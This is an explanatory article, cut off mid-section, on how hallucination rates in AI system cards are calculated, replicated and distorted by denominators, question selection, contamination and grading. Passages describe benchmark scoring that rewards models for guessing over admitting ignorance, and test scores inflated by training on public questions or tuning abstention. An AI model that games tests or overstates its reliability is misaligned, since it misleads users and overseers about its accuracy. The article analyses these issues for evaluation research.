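# Hallucination rates in AI model cards: how they are measured, whether outsiders have reproduced them, and how far to trust a single developer's test

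## What a hallucination rate is and how it is calculated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things as fact. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. Developers often publish a hallucination rate for a new model, usually in its system card (or model card), the document where they report the model's tests and known limits at release. They mostly use the rate to show that the new model hallucinates less than the old one or, occasionally, more.

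OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI warned that such conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates should not be taken as rates in everyday use. To judge whether anyone outside OpenAI has reproduced this result, we first need to decide what would count as the same result, because developers and evaluators use "hallucination rate" for several different fractions.

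The Astra figure is a developer-run result, meaning that the company that made the model also produced the score. An external evaluator is a person or body that tests a model it did not build, so the same evaluator can be external for one model but not for another. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They worked at OpenAI and ran the test on OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude, so their score for GPT-4o is developer-run and their score for Claude is external, though it comes from a competitor. The results in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, are external for GPT-4o and Claude but not for Meta's own Llama models.

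### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the source text the user supplied. These two kinds of error need different tests. In a closed-book test, the evaluator asks questions without giving the model documents or web search, to measure what it can recall. In a grounded test, the evaluator supplies a text, asks for a summary or an answer drawn from it, and checks whether the output is faithful to it. The same sentence can pass one test and fail the other. Bang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the source.

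Definitions of hallucination differ. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Bang and colleagues object that defining hallucination this way conflates two problems. They define a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and they treat falsehood separately, as a matter of factuality. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris Games, that answer is out of date and therefore a factual failure, but by their definition it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

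The distinction is fair and matters to developers, since the two faults need different fixes. It makes less difference than one might expect to someone comparing published rates. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They mark each answer against a reference answer, much as other closed-book tests do.

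An abstention is a response that gives no specific answer, such as "I don't know." If models never abstained, every response would be right or wrong, and the hallucination rate would be 100% minus accuracy. But models abstain at very different rates, so the hallucination rate also depends on how a test counts abstentions.

### One name for three fractions

Wei and colleagues sort every response to a SimpleQA question into one of three grades. A correct response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, and a hedge does not rescue it: where the question asks which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match and the answer is Wout Weghorst, a response that names Weghorst and adds, doubtfully, that Virgil van Dijk scored too counts as incorrect. The remaining responses, such as "I don't know" or a suggestion to look the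 match up, count as not attempted. Write c for the share of right answers, i for the share of wrong ones and a for the share of abstentions, so that the three add up to 100%. Evaluators then publish any of these under the name of hallucination rate:

- wrong over all questions: i / (c + i + a)
- wrong over attempted questions: i / (c + i)
- wrong over questions not answered correctly: i / (i + a)

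In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI divided wrong answers by all questions. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted questions, which equals 100% minus SimpleQA's "correct given attempted" measure. The last fraction comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. They add a grade for partly correct answers. For example, if the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. Partly correct answers count only in the denominator, so the full formula is i / (p + i + a), where p is the partly correct share. The firm's results page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula.

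OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists an accuracy and a hallucination rate on SimpleQA, without web access, for seven models, but doesn't state the denominator. A blog post that OpenAI published a month later shows that the denominator is all questions. It gives the small model gpt-5-thinking-mini 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstained, and the older o4-mini 24%, 75% and 1%, and each set adds up to 100%. The larger gpt-5-thinking, with 55% right and 40% wrong, must then have abstained on the remaining 5%. The system card's text describes SimpleQA as a measure of accuracy for attempted answers, which would suggest dividing wrong answers by attempted ones instead. On that reading, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have abstained on about 70% of the questions rather than 52%.

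| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong over all | Wrong over attempted | Wrong over not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The older o4-mini has the highest hallucination rate in every column, but the ranking of the two GPT-5 models depends on the denominator. The small model has a lower rate than the large one over all questions (26% against 40%) and over the questions each model failed to get right (33% against 89%). It has a higher rate over attempted questions (54% against 42%). All nine rates come from the same responses and the same grades.

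Each column is a valid measure of something different that a user might want to know. "Wrong over all" is the chance that a question drawn from this test gets a false answer. "Wrong over attempted" is the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask how far they can rely on a chatbot. "Wrong over not right" measures restraint, or how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance when it fails to produce the right one.

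This last rate can be high even when a model is rarely wrong. A model that answered 99 questions in 100 correctly and got the other one wrong would have a rate of 100%. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's o3 has 54% right and 46% wrong, which leaves no abstentions after rounding and also gives a rate of 100%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose that gpt-5-thinking-mini learned the answers to half of the questions on which it now abstains, and changed in no other way. Its wrong answers would stay at 26% of all questions and fall from 54% to 35% of attempted questions, but they would rise from 33% to 50% of questions not answered correctly.

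A hallucination rate of this kind should be reported with the model's accuracy, as Jackson and colleagues do. They found that GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies only to the 61% of questions the model failed to get right, so it gave a wrong answer to about half of all questions (81% of 61% is 49%). A reader who sees only the 81% may think that four in five answers were false.

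A model can also lower its score on the other two fractions by declining questions. A model that declined every question would score 0% on wrong over all, and one that answered a single easy question correctly and declined the rest would score 0% on wrong over attempted. For this reason, Bang and colleagues publish a refusal rate next to their hallucination rate. A reader who knows two of the three shares can work out every fraction above, but a reader who has only a hallucination rate can't convert it into the others.

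The choice of fraction can decide whether a new model counts as better or worse than its predecessor. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore higher as a share of all questions and, if partly correct answers are ignored, as a share of questions not answered correctly. As a share of attempted questions, the rate could be higher or lower, depending on whether incorrect or correct answers grew by a larger proportion. Anthropic summarized the change with a net accuracy score, which was slightly lower for the new model.

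### Accuracy and the incentive to guess

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's blog post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that reporting accuracy alone is part of the reason hallucinations persist. Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has any chance q of being right, its expected score is q from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing is always the better policy. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, and over thousands of questions it will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

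On SimpleQA, o4-mini has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%, but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning, coding or general knowledge, and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide an "I don't know" may still rank below a fair response that contains a hallucination.

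"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues soundly that guessing maximizes a model's score on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, since a guess has some chance of being right. Its claim that these benchmarks contribute to hallucination is weaker. The scoring argument doesn't show how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from developers chasing high scores, and the paper says only that optimizing for these benchmarks "may" foster hallucinations. The paper also traces hallucinations to pretraining, the earlier stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. It shows that we should expect some false output even if that text contains no errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the resulting model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions.

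Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. An evaluator picks a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, a right one gains 1 and an abstention scores 0. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5 and nine at t = 0.9. Wei and colleagues had suggested a similar fixed penalty in the SimpleQA paper. Jackson and colleagues adopted the one-point version for their headline score, the Omniscience Index, which is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions and runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

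Applied to the SimpleQA figures, the one-point penalty gives 15 for gpt-5-thinking, −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. The order of the two GPT-5 models depends on the size of the penalty. The large model's share of right answers is 33 points higher and its share of wrong answers 14 points higher, so the small model overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 2.4 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of roughly 70%. Someone who wants help with a pub quiz and someone who looks up drug doses could reasonably rank the two models in opposite orders. Neither model was told of a penalty during the test, and either might have abstained more often if it had been. A single net score is therefore no more neutral than a single rate, but the penalty makes the trade-off visible, while a choice of denominator tends to hide it.

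### Single claims and whole responses

Short questions with one answer are easy to grade, but people also ask chatbots for biographies, explanations and advice, and a reply of several paragraphs can contain dozens of factual claims. Two common measures of error in these longer replies are the claim-level rate, which is the share of factual claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate, which is the share of responses that contain at least one wrong claim.

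If each claim is wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, then a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a claim-level rate of 1%, about 10% of ten-claim responses and about 26% of thirty-claim responses will contain an error. A developer could therefore truthfully report the same model's hallucination rate as 1%, 10% or 26%, depending on whether it counts claims or responses and how many claims each response contains.

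Errors in real text are probably not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong at once, and the more errors cluster in a few responses, the fewer responses contain one. If every claim in a bad response is false and all other responses are error-free, a 1% claim-level rate gives a 1% response-level rate. If no response contains more than one error, the same claim-level rate gives a response-level rate of 10% for ten-claim responses and 30% for thirty-claim responses. Assuming independence gives a result close to this upper limit, so the formula is best read as a rough ceiling.

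Response length matters for the same reason. A developer can lower a response-level rate by training a model to write shorter replies, even if its individual claims are no more reliable. It can lower a claim-level rate by training the model to add safe, obvious claims, which make the false ones a smaller share of the total. To guard against very short answers in their long-form test, Bang and colleagues combine precision, the share of a response's claims that Wikipedia supports, with a recall measure that counts up to 32 supported claims. Claude 3 Haiku scores 65% on precision and Claude 3 Sonnet 57%, but both score 58.5 on the combined measure because Sonnet's responses contained more supported claims as well as more errors.

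The GPT-5 card includes both claim-level and response-level results for the same test, which used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI found that gpt-5-main had a claim-level rate 26% lower than GPT-4o's and 44% fewer responses with at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking compared with o3, the reductions were 65% and 78%. If errors were independent and replies equal in length, the claim-level reductions would not explain the larger response-level ones, because a cut in the claim-level rate would always produce a somewhat smaller proportional cut at the response level. For example, halving the claim-level rate from 2% to 1% in thirty-claim replies lowers the response-level rate from 45% to 26%, a fall of 43%.

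Something besides the overall claim error rate must therefore have changed. OpenAI counted both minor and major errors at the claim level but only major ones at the response level, so a sharper drop in major errors would produce this pattern. Shorter replies, or errors concentrated in fewer replies, would also produce it. The published percentages don't show which of these happened. They are also relative, so "65% smaller" could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

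### What it would take to find the same result

An outsider can check a published rate through a rerun or a conceptual replication. A rerun tests the same model again with the same questions, grading and settings. It can expose a mistake in the original work or a result that was due to chance, but it cannot show that the result holds beyond those questions, since any flaw in them will affect every rerun. A conceptual replication can show this because it tests the same claim with different questions or different grading. If its result differs from the original, however, it is unclear whether the developer was wrong or the two tests measured different things.

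Developers decide whether outsiders can rerun a test or only attempt a conceptual replication. OpenAI published the SimpleQA questions and the grader's instructions, so anyone with access to a model can attempt a rerun. Outsiders who don't have the user-flagged conversations used in the Astra card can attempt only a conceptual replication. Even when the questions are public, it can be unclear whether two tests used the same version of a model. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that its comparison figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the figures at launch. Wei and colleagues date their version of Claude 3 Haiku to 7 March 2024 and their version of Claude 3 Sonnet to 29 February, while Bang and colleagues give these dates in reverse.

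Those two papers are a good example of a conceptual replication because three models appear in both. SimpleQA uses questions chosen for their difficulty, while Bang and colleagues generated theirs from Wikipedia pages and used a different model to grade the answers. The SimpleQA rates below are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Abstained, Wei and colleagues | Abstained, Bang and colleagues | Wrong over attempted, Wei and colleagues | Wrong over attempted, Bang and colleagues |
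|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 4% | 61% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 64% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75% | 57% | 77% | 56% |

The hallucination rates themselves did not replicate. They differ by 16 to 28 percentage points between the two tests, and nobody could have predicted one set from the other. The ranking replicated in part, with GPT-4o lowest in both tests but the two Claude models changing places. The pattern of abstention replicated best. In both tests GPT-4o answered nearly every question and the Claude models declined more than half, an agreement that Bang and colleagues also point out. The comparison between models also depended on the denominator in both tests. GPT-4o was wrong less often than Claude 3 Haiku when it answered, but it gave more wrong answers as a share of all questions: 61% against 20% on SimpleQA, and 43% against 19% on the Wikipedia questions.

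A model's absolute score is the least stable part of any such result because it depends on the questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test, and most models' net scores fell. The firm attributed the drop to the new dataset, not to changes in the models. Rankings are more stable. Across 86 models, net scores on the new version's public and private questions correlate at 0.991, and they differ by an average of only 0.2 points on the 200-point scale. But the same firm built both sets for the same benchmark, so the agreement mainly shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole. It doesn't show whether a second evaluator with its own questions would get the same ranking.

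A system card usually also claims that a new model hallucinates less than its predecessor. A second test can confirm the direction of that change even if it finds different rates and a different size of change. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. On prompts like those of ChatGPT users, the claim-level rate was 65% lower; on long-form questions from two public benchmarks, the new model made over five times fewer errors; and on SimpleQA, the rate over all questions fell from 46% to 40%, a reduction of about an eighth. All three results show an improvement, but its size varies widely between tests. Agreement on direction alone is also weak evidence, because, ties aside, a second test that measured only noise would agree with the developer about half the time.

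## How the choice of questions changes the rate

The three tests in the GPT-5 card gave very different reductions partly because OpenAI used different questions in each. Benchmark designers decide which subjects to cover, how obscure the facts are, and whether a model answers in a phrase, in several paragraphs or over a whole conversation. They also decide which draft questions to discard, what counts as the right answer, and whether to publish the questions. Each decision can change the hallucination rate, often by different amounts for different models.

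### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

SimpleQA is hard by design. Human annotators wrote its questions and read answers to each draft from four OpenAI models. Wei and colleagues let them keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This practice, called adversarial filtering, raises the hallucination rate because it discards the questions that models answer reliably. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let some easier questions through.

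Selecting questions that a model has failed can raise its hallucination rate, by an amount that depends on whether its errors are random or persistent. Suppose a model answers 90% of an annotator's draft questions correctly, and the annotator keeps a question if any of four attempts is wrong. If every question carries the same 10% risk of error, the annotator keeps about a third of them, and the model still gets 10% of those wrong in a fresh run. If the model always fails the same tenth of the questions, the annotator keeps only those, and the rate is 100%. Real models fall between these cases, so nobody can calculate the rate on ordinary questions from the rate on filtered ones.

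Wei and colleagues recognized that the filter might have made the test hard only for OpenAI's own models, so they used Claude's scores as a check. Claude also got fewer than half the questions right, so the test is clearly not hard only for OpenAI's models. The filter could still have put those models at a smaller disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 44.5% of the questions it answered, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. The filter could have caused that gap, but so could Claude's leaving 35% of the questions unanswered, since those were probably the ones it was least likely to get right.

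The filter matters most when a developer compares two generations. If questions are in the test because an old model failed them, a new model that makes just as many mistakes, but on different questions, will look more truthful. The user-flagged conversations behind the Astra result are similar, since users picked out prompts on which an earlier model had failed. OpenAI's warning about those prompts concerns the level of the error rates, but the selection can also exaggerate the improvement if the comparison model is the one that users flagged or a close relative of it.

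### What Google DeepMind changed in SimpleQA

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Google Research cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000. They found the original set repetitive. Nearly a third of its answers are dates. It has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because individual annotators reused a formula that worked.

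The team tracked how Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each step. The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts about 99% of the questions, so its F1 nearly equals its accuracy, and a one-point gain means about one percentage point fewer wrong answers.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
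|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
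| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three steps removed more than half of the questions and hardly changed the score. Repetition makes a test less informative, because 119 questions about Colombian towns measure little more than ten would, but it doesn't necessarily make the test harder or easier.

Fixing the reference answers raised the score by 4.4 points. In the last step, Haas and colleagues dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. They dropped these questions because cleaning had made the test easier and they wanted to leave developers room for improvement, not because of the questions' quality.

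Across the 13 models the team tested, the average F1 is only 0.3 points lower on the new set than on the old one, because the effects of cleaning and filtering roughly cancel out. Individual models' scores changed much more. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. As a result, o4-mini went from 2.6 points behind Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.7 points ahead. The same grader marked both sets, so the change comes from the questions and their reference answers.

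The filter probably explains much of this pattern. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions or cut questions from a topic, they preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. The two Claude models that lost points are closely related to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 12.1 points on the original questions and by 17.4 on the new ones, but part of the larger lead probably arises because Google's selection put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, rather than from OpenAI's progress.

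### Wrong and over-precise reference answers

A faulty reference answer usually pushes the hallucination rate up, because the grader marks a true answer as false. Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this in SimpleQA by having a second annotator answer every question independently and keeping only those on which the two agreed. They also required sources from at least two websites. A third annotator then answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions, and a model graded 56 of those answers as wrong. The team read all 56 and traced 15 to the grader, 13 to carelessness by the third annotator and 28 to the questions. They estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance. Others had more than one right answer. For example, the Pacific National Exhibition, an annual fair in Vancouver, showed John Lennon's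 psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

A 3% error rate in SimpleQA itself matters much more for a model that is wrong on 5% of the questions than for one that is wrong on 60%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark described below, reports that GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA when it can search the web. Mistakes in SimpleQA could account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%. At that level, a difference of a point or two between models may show only which one gives the same wrong answers as the annotators.

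The true share of faulty questions may also be higher than 3%. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 questions they checked, or 12%, because sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 3%, because they applied different criteria and had already favored questions that several models failed. Favoring such questions raises the share of faulty ones, since a good model will be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. For example, if 3% of the questions in a set have wrong reference answers and models fail 40% of the sound ones, keeping only the failed questions produces a set in which about 7% are faulty.

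Reference answers can also be too precise. SimpleQA's grader required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure. For a question about how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the reference was 2,111,578, and the grader marked 2,111,532 as wrong. That answer is strictly an error, but few people would call a difference of 46 visitors a hallucination. Haas and colleagues rewrote such reference answers to include a range, usually about 1% either way for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones. This step alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points.

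### Subject and rarity

Models make fewer mistakes about well-documented subjects, so test authors can lower the rate by asking about those and raise it by asking about obscure ones. SimpleQA combines the two. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of its questions, but the annotators looked for details that GPT-4 would miss. One of the published examples asks for the surname of the woman a British linguist married in 1985, which someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay is unlikely to need.

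*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test drawn from questions that reflect the interests of many users. Wikipedia had to support every answer, so the facts were probably in a model's training data, which should lower the hallucination rate. But the test keeps only questions that models found difficult, which raises the rate. The measured rate therefore overstates how often a model is wrong about the subjects people care about.

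Models also hallucinate more about obscure facts than about invented ones. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks from local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. They used the same question templates for artworks and papers that did not exist. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because invented titles are absent from the training data, while obscure ones appear just enough to make a guess worthwhile. Bang and colleagues had made a similar observation with invented entities. If this is right, a developer who tests a model on made-up names will report a lower hallucination rate than one who tests it on minor real ones, and readers will learn little from that rate about the more common danger of hallucinations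 about real things.

The mix of subjects affects rankings as well as rates. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science. The overall winner therefore depended partly on how many questions each of the six domains contributed.

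### Long answers and long conversations

Short questions make a model commit to one specific fact. In a longer answer, the model can choose to mention facts it knows well, which should lower the claim-level rate. But Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less in open-ended answers than on short questions, which removes one way of avoiding an error. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions also does well in long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks evaluate the two separately. It proposes asking for the same five facts twice, once in five short questions and once in a single combined question, so that only the form changes.

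HalluHard is a test of long answers in which almost every design choice makes hallucination more likely. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The team used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical questions from published guidelines. Half of the research papers have 5 to 30 citations and half have more than 1,000.

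Each conversation then runs as follows:

1. The model answers the opening question, with an instruction to cite a source for its factual claims.
2. A second model, playing the user, reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. The tested model answers with the whole conversation in view.
3. The second model writes another follow-up, which gives three answers in all.
4. For law, research and medicine, an automated judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited source and reads it. A claim counts as hallucinated if the citation is wrong or the source does not support the claim.
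5. For programming, where answers seldom cite sources, the judge reads the whole answer. It counts the answer as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls anything that doesn't exist.

Without web search, GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 46.9% in law, 87.3% in research, 83.8% in medicine and 41.2% in programming. The headline figure of 64.8% is the plain average of these four rates, although the programming rate is measured per response and the other three per claim. The three per-claim rates alone average 72.7%.

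OpenAI has also tested its models on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions. Fan and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that the GPT-5 family without browsing hallucinates in around 1% of its claims there, whereas the same generation of models hallucinates in most of its claims on the long-form test above. Both figures can be correct, because the tests differ in at least four ways.

The benchmarks differ most obviously in their subjects. Long-form benchmarks such as LongFact tend to use topics that the web covers extensively, while HalluHard includes rarely cited papers and the details of clinical guidelines. Rarity can't fully explain the difference in rates, however, because GPT-5-thinking failed on nearly half of its claims even in law, the easiest of the three subjects with citations.

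The citation requirement probably matters more. LongFact passes a claim if a search finds support for it anywhere, while HalluHard requires the model to name a source from memory and that source to support the claim. Fan and colleagues published a breakdown for a later model, GPT-5.2-thinking, on the research questions without search. It failed on 75.3% of its claims and got the reference wrong in 28.1%, so about 47% of its claims cited a real source that did not support them. Some of these claims were false, and others may have been true but cited the wrong paper. The rate doesn't separate the two, so GPT-5-thinking's 64.8% should not be read as the share of its statements that are untrue. The stricter standard is still the right one for a lawyer or doctor who intends to rely on the citation.

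The rate also changes with the length of the conversation. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination became more frequent in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again later. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Another possible cause is that follow-up questions ask for finer detail. Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for programming, where the rate fell in later turns because the requests became narrower and left less room for invention. A test that stopped after one answer would have produced a lower rate in the subjects with citations and a higher one in programming.

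One invented function in a long program makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. Counting by response makes the programming rate higher than counting by claim would, but this can't explain the gap with LongFact, because GPT-5-thinking did better in programming than in any other subject. Fan and colleagues changed the subjects, the citation rule and the number of turns at once, so their results don't show how much of the gap each change explains.

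The follow-up questions also make the test harder to repeat exactly. The second model writes them in response to the tested model's latest answer, so two tested models get the same opening question but different follow-ups. A rerun on the same model would probably produce different follow-ups too.

### How AA-Omniscience changed between versions

A new version of a benchmark can show how the choice of questions changes the hallucination rate, because the same models answer different questions. The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Jackson and colleagues used a language-model agent to generate them from academic and industry sources. They published 600 and kept the rest private.

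Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, so Artificial Analysis must have dropped at least 2,400 of the earlier version's 5,400 private questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the 600 published questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and updated those that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

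The removal of easy questions can explain why most models' net scores fell, but it can't explain a change in the firm's hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly. A question that a model gets right appears in neither half of that fraction, so removing it changes nothing. Take a model that faces 1,000 questions, and remove 200 that it answers correctly:

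| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Wrong over all | Wrong over attempted | Wrong over not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 200 | 300 | 30 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| After | 300 | 200 | 300 | 12.5 | 25% | 40% | 40% |

The same pruning raises two of the hallucination rates but doesn't change the third, which AA-Omniscience uses. If a model's AA-Omniscience rate changed between versions, something else must be the cause. The model may guess more or less often on the new questions than it did on the old ones, or the firm may have removed questions that most models answered correctly but this one did not. Corrections to the reference answers could also mean that some answers previously marked wrong are now marked right.

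A change in grading could also have contributed. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its wider index of tests in August, and scores on the affected tests rose slightly. If AA-Omniscience was among them, the difference between an early result on the old version and a result on the new one would reflect both the new questions and the new grader.

The new results page from Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, the lowest hallucination rate of all the models listed, at 4%. The page shows how net scores changed between the old and new versions of the test, but it gives no hallucination rates from the old version to compare with Argon's 4%. A higher rate for Argon reported elsewhere may come from the old version, so the difference wouldn't by itself show that Google has made the model more truthful. The change in net scores is a useful warning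 about comparing results across versions, but so much of the test changed at once that the effect of any single change is unclear.

### Public and private questions

Published test questions and answers can end up in the text developers use to train later models, which is called contamination. Contamination usually lowers the hallucination rate, because the model can repeat memorized answers without becoming more reliable about anything else. Ordinary learning, such as picking up a fact about Colombian towns from an encyclopedia, is different. Developers can also tune a model to a public test without training on its answers, for example by adjusting how readily it abstains on questions of that type.

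SimpleQA has been public since 2024. The new version from Haas and colleagues takes all of its questions from the original, so they were already public, and correcting the answers doesn't change that.

The effect of contamination on a hallucination rate depends on the rate's denominator. If the model in the table above had memorized the answers to a random fifth of the original 1,000 questions, it would have 600 right answers, 160 wrong ones and 240 abstentions. Its rate would fall from 20% to 16% over all questions and from 29% to 21% over attempted ones, but it would stay at 40% over questions not answered correctly. A stable rate over questions not answered correctly is therefore no evidence that a test is free of contamination. Accuracy is a better indicator, because it would rise from 50% to 60%.

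One way to detect contamination is to compare public questions with private ones of the same kind, since only the public ones should become easier over time. Artificial Analysis found a close match between the two in version 1.1, but this is almost no evidence either way, because the firm had only just released the new public questions and the 86 models could hardly have trained on them. The comparison will become informative when someone repeats it with models trained after October 2026. The 600 questions from the original version would have been a better test, since they had been public for almost a year. Jackson and colleagues had released them to help laboratories develop more factual models, which could easily include training on them.

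Keeping questions private prevents most of this, but it also makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to find. Haas and colleagues could find the duplicates and conflicting sources in SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published every question. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis can audit the private part of AA-Omniscience in the same way. The firm corrected ambiguous and faulty questions for the new version without stating how many there were, and outsiders cannot count the ones that remain. Private questions are also not fully secret, because an evaluator testing a commercial model must send them to the developer's servers, although it can withhold the reference answers.

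Publishing a representative sample and replacing it from time to time, as Artificial Analysis has now done, seems a sensible compromise. Outsiders can judge the style and quality of the questions from the sample, while most of the test stays private.

The usual argument for keeping test questions private is much weaker when the developer runs the test. Privacy protects a result when the people who hold the questions don't also train the model. If a developer keeps its own test private, outsiders cannot check the questions, and only the developer's own discipline guards against training on them or using scores on them to choose between versions of a model.

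## How the grading changes the rate

Every test needs a grader to decide which answers are wrong. The grader may be a person, a language model or a smaller classifier. People are slow and expensive, so evaluators leave most of the grading to models. Those models make mistakes too, and when hallucinations are rare, grading mistakes can account for much of the published rate.

### Comparing a short answer with a reference

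Tests with short answers have the simplest graders. The evaluator gives a language model, acting as the grader, the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and it picks a label such as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader only has to decide whether the response agrees with the reference answer, so it doesn't need to know the answer itself.

Even SimpleQA's grader is occasionally wrong. In Wei and colleagues' check, it rejected 15 right answers, about 1.6% of all the right answers. That count leaves out any wrong answers it accepted.

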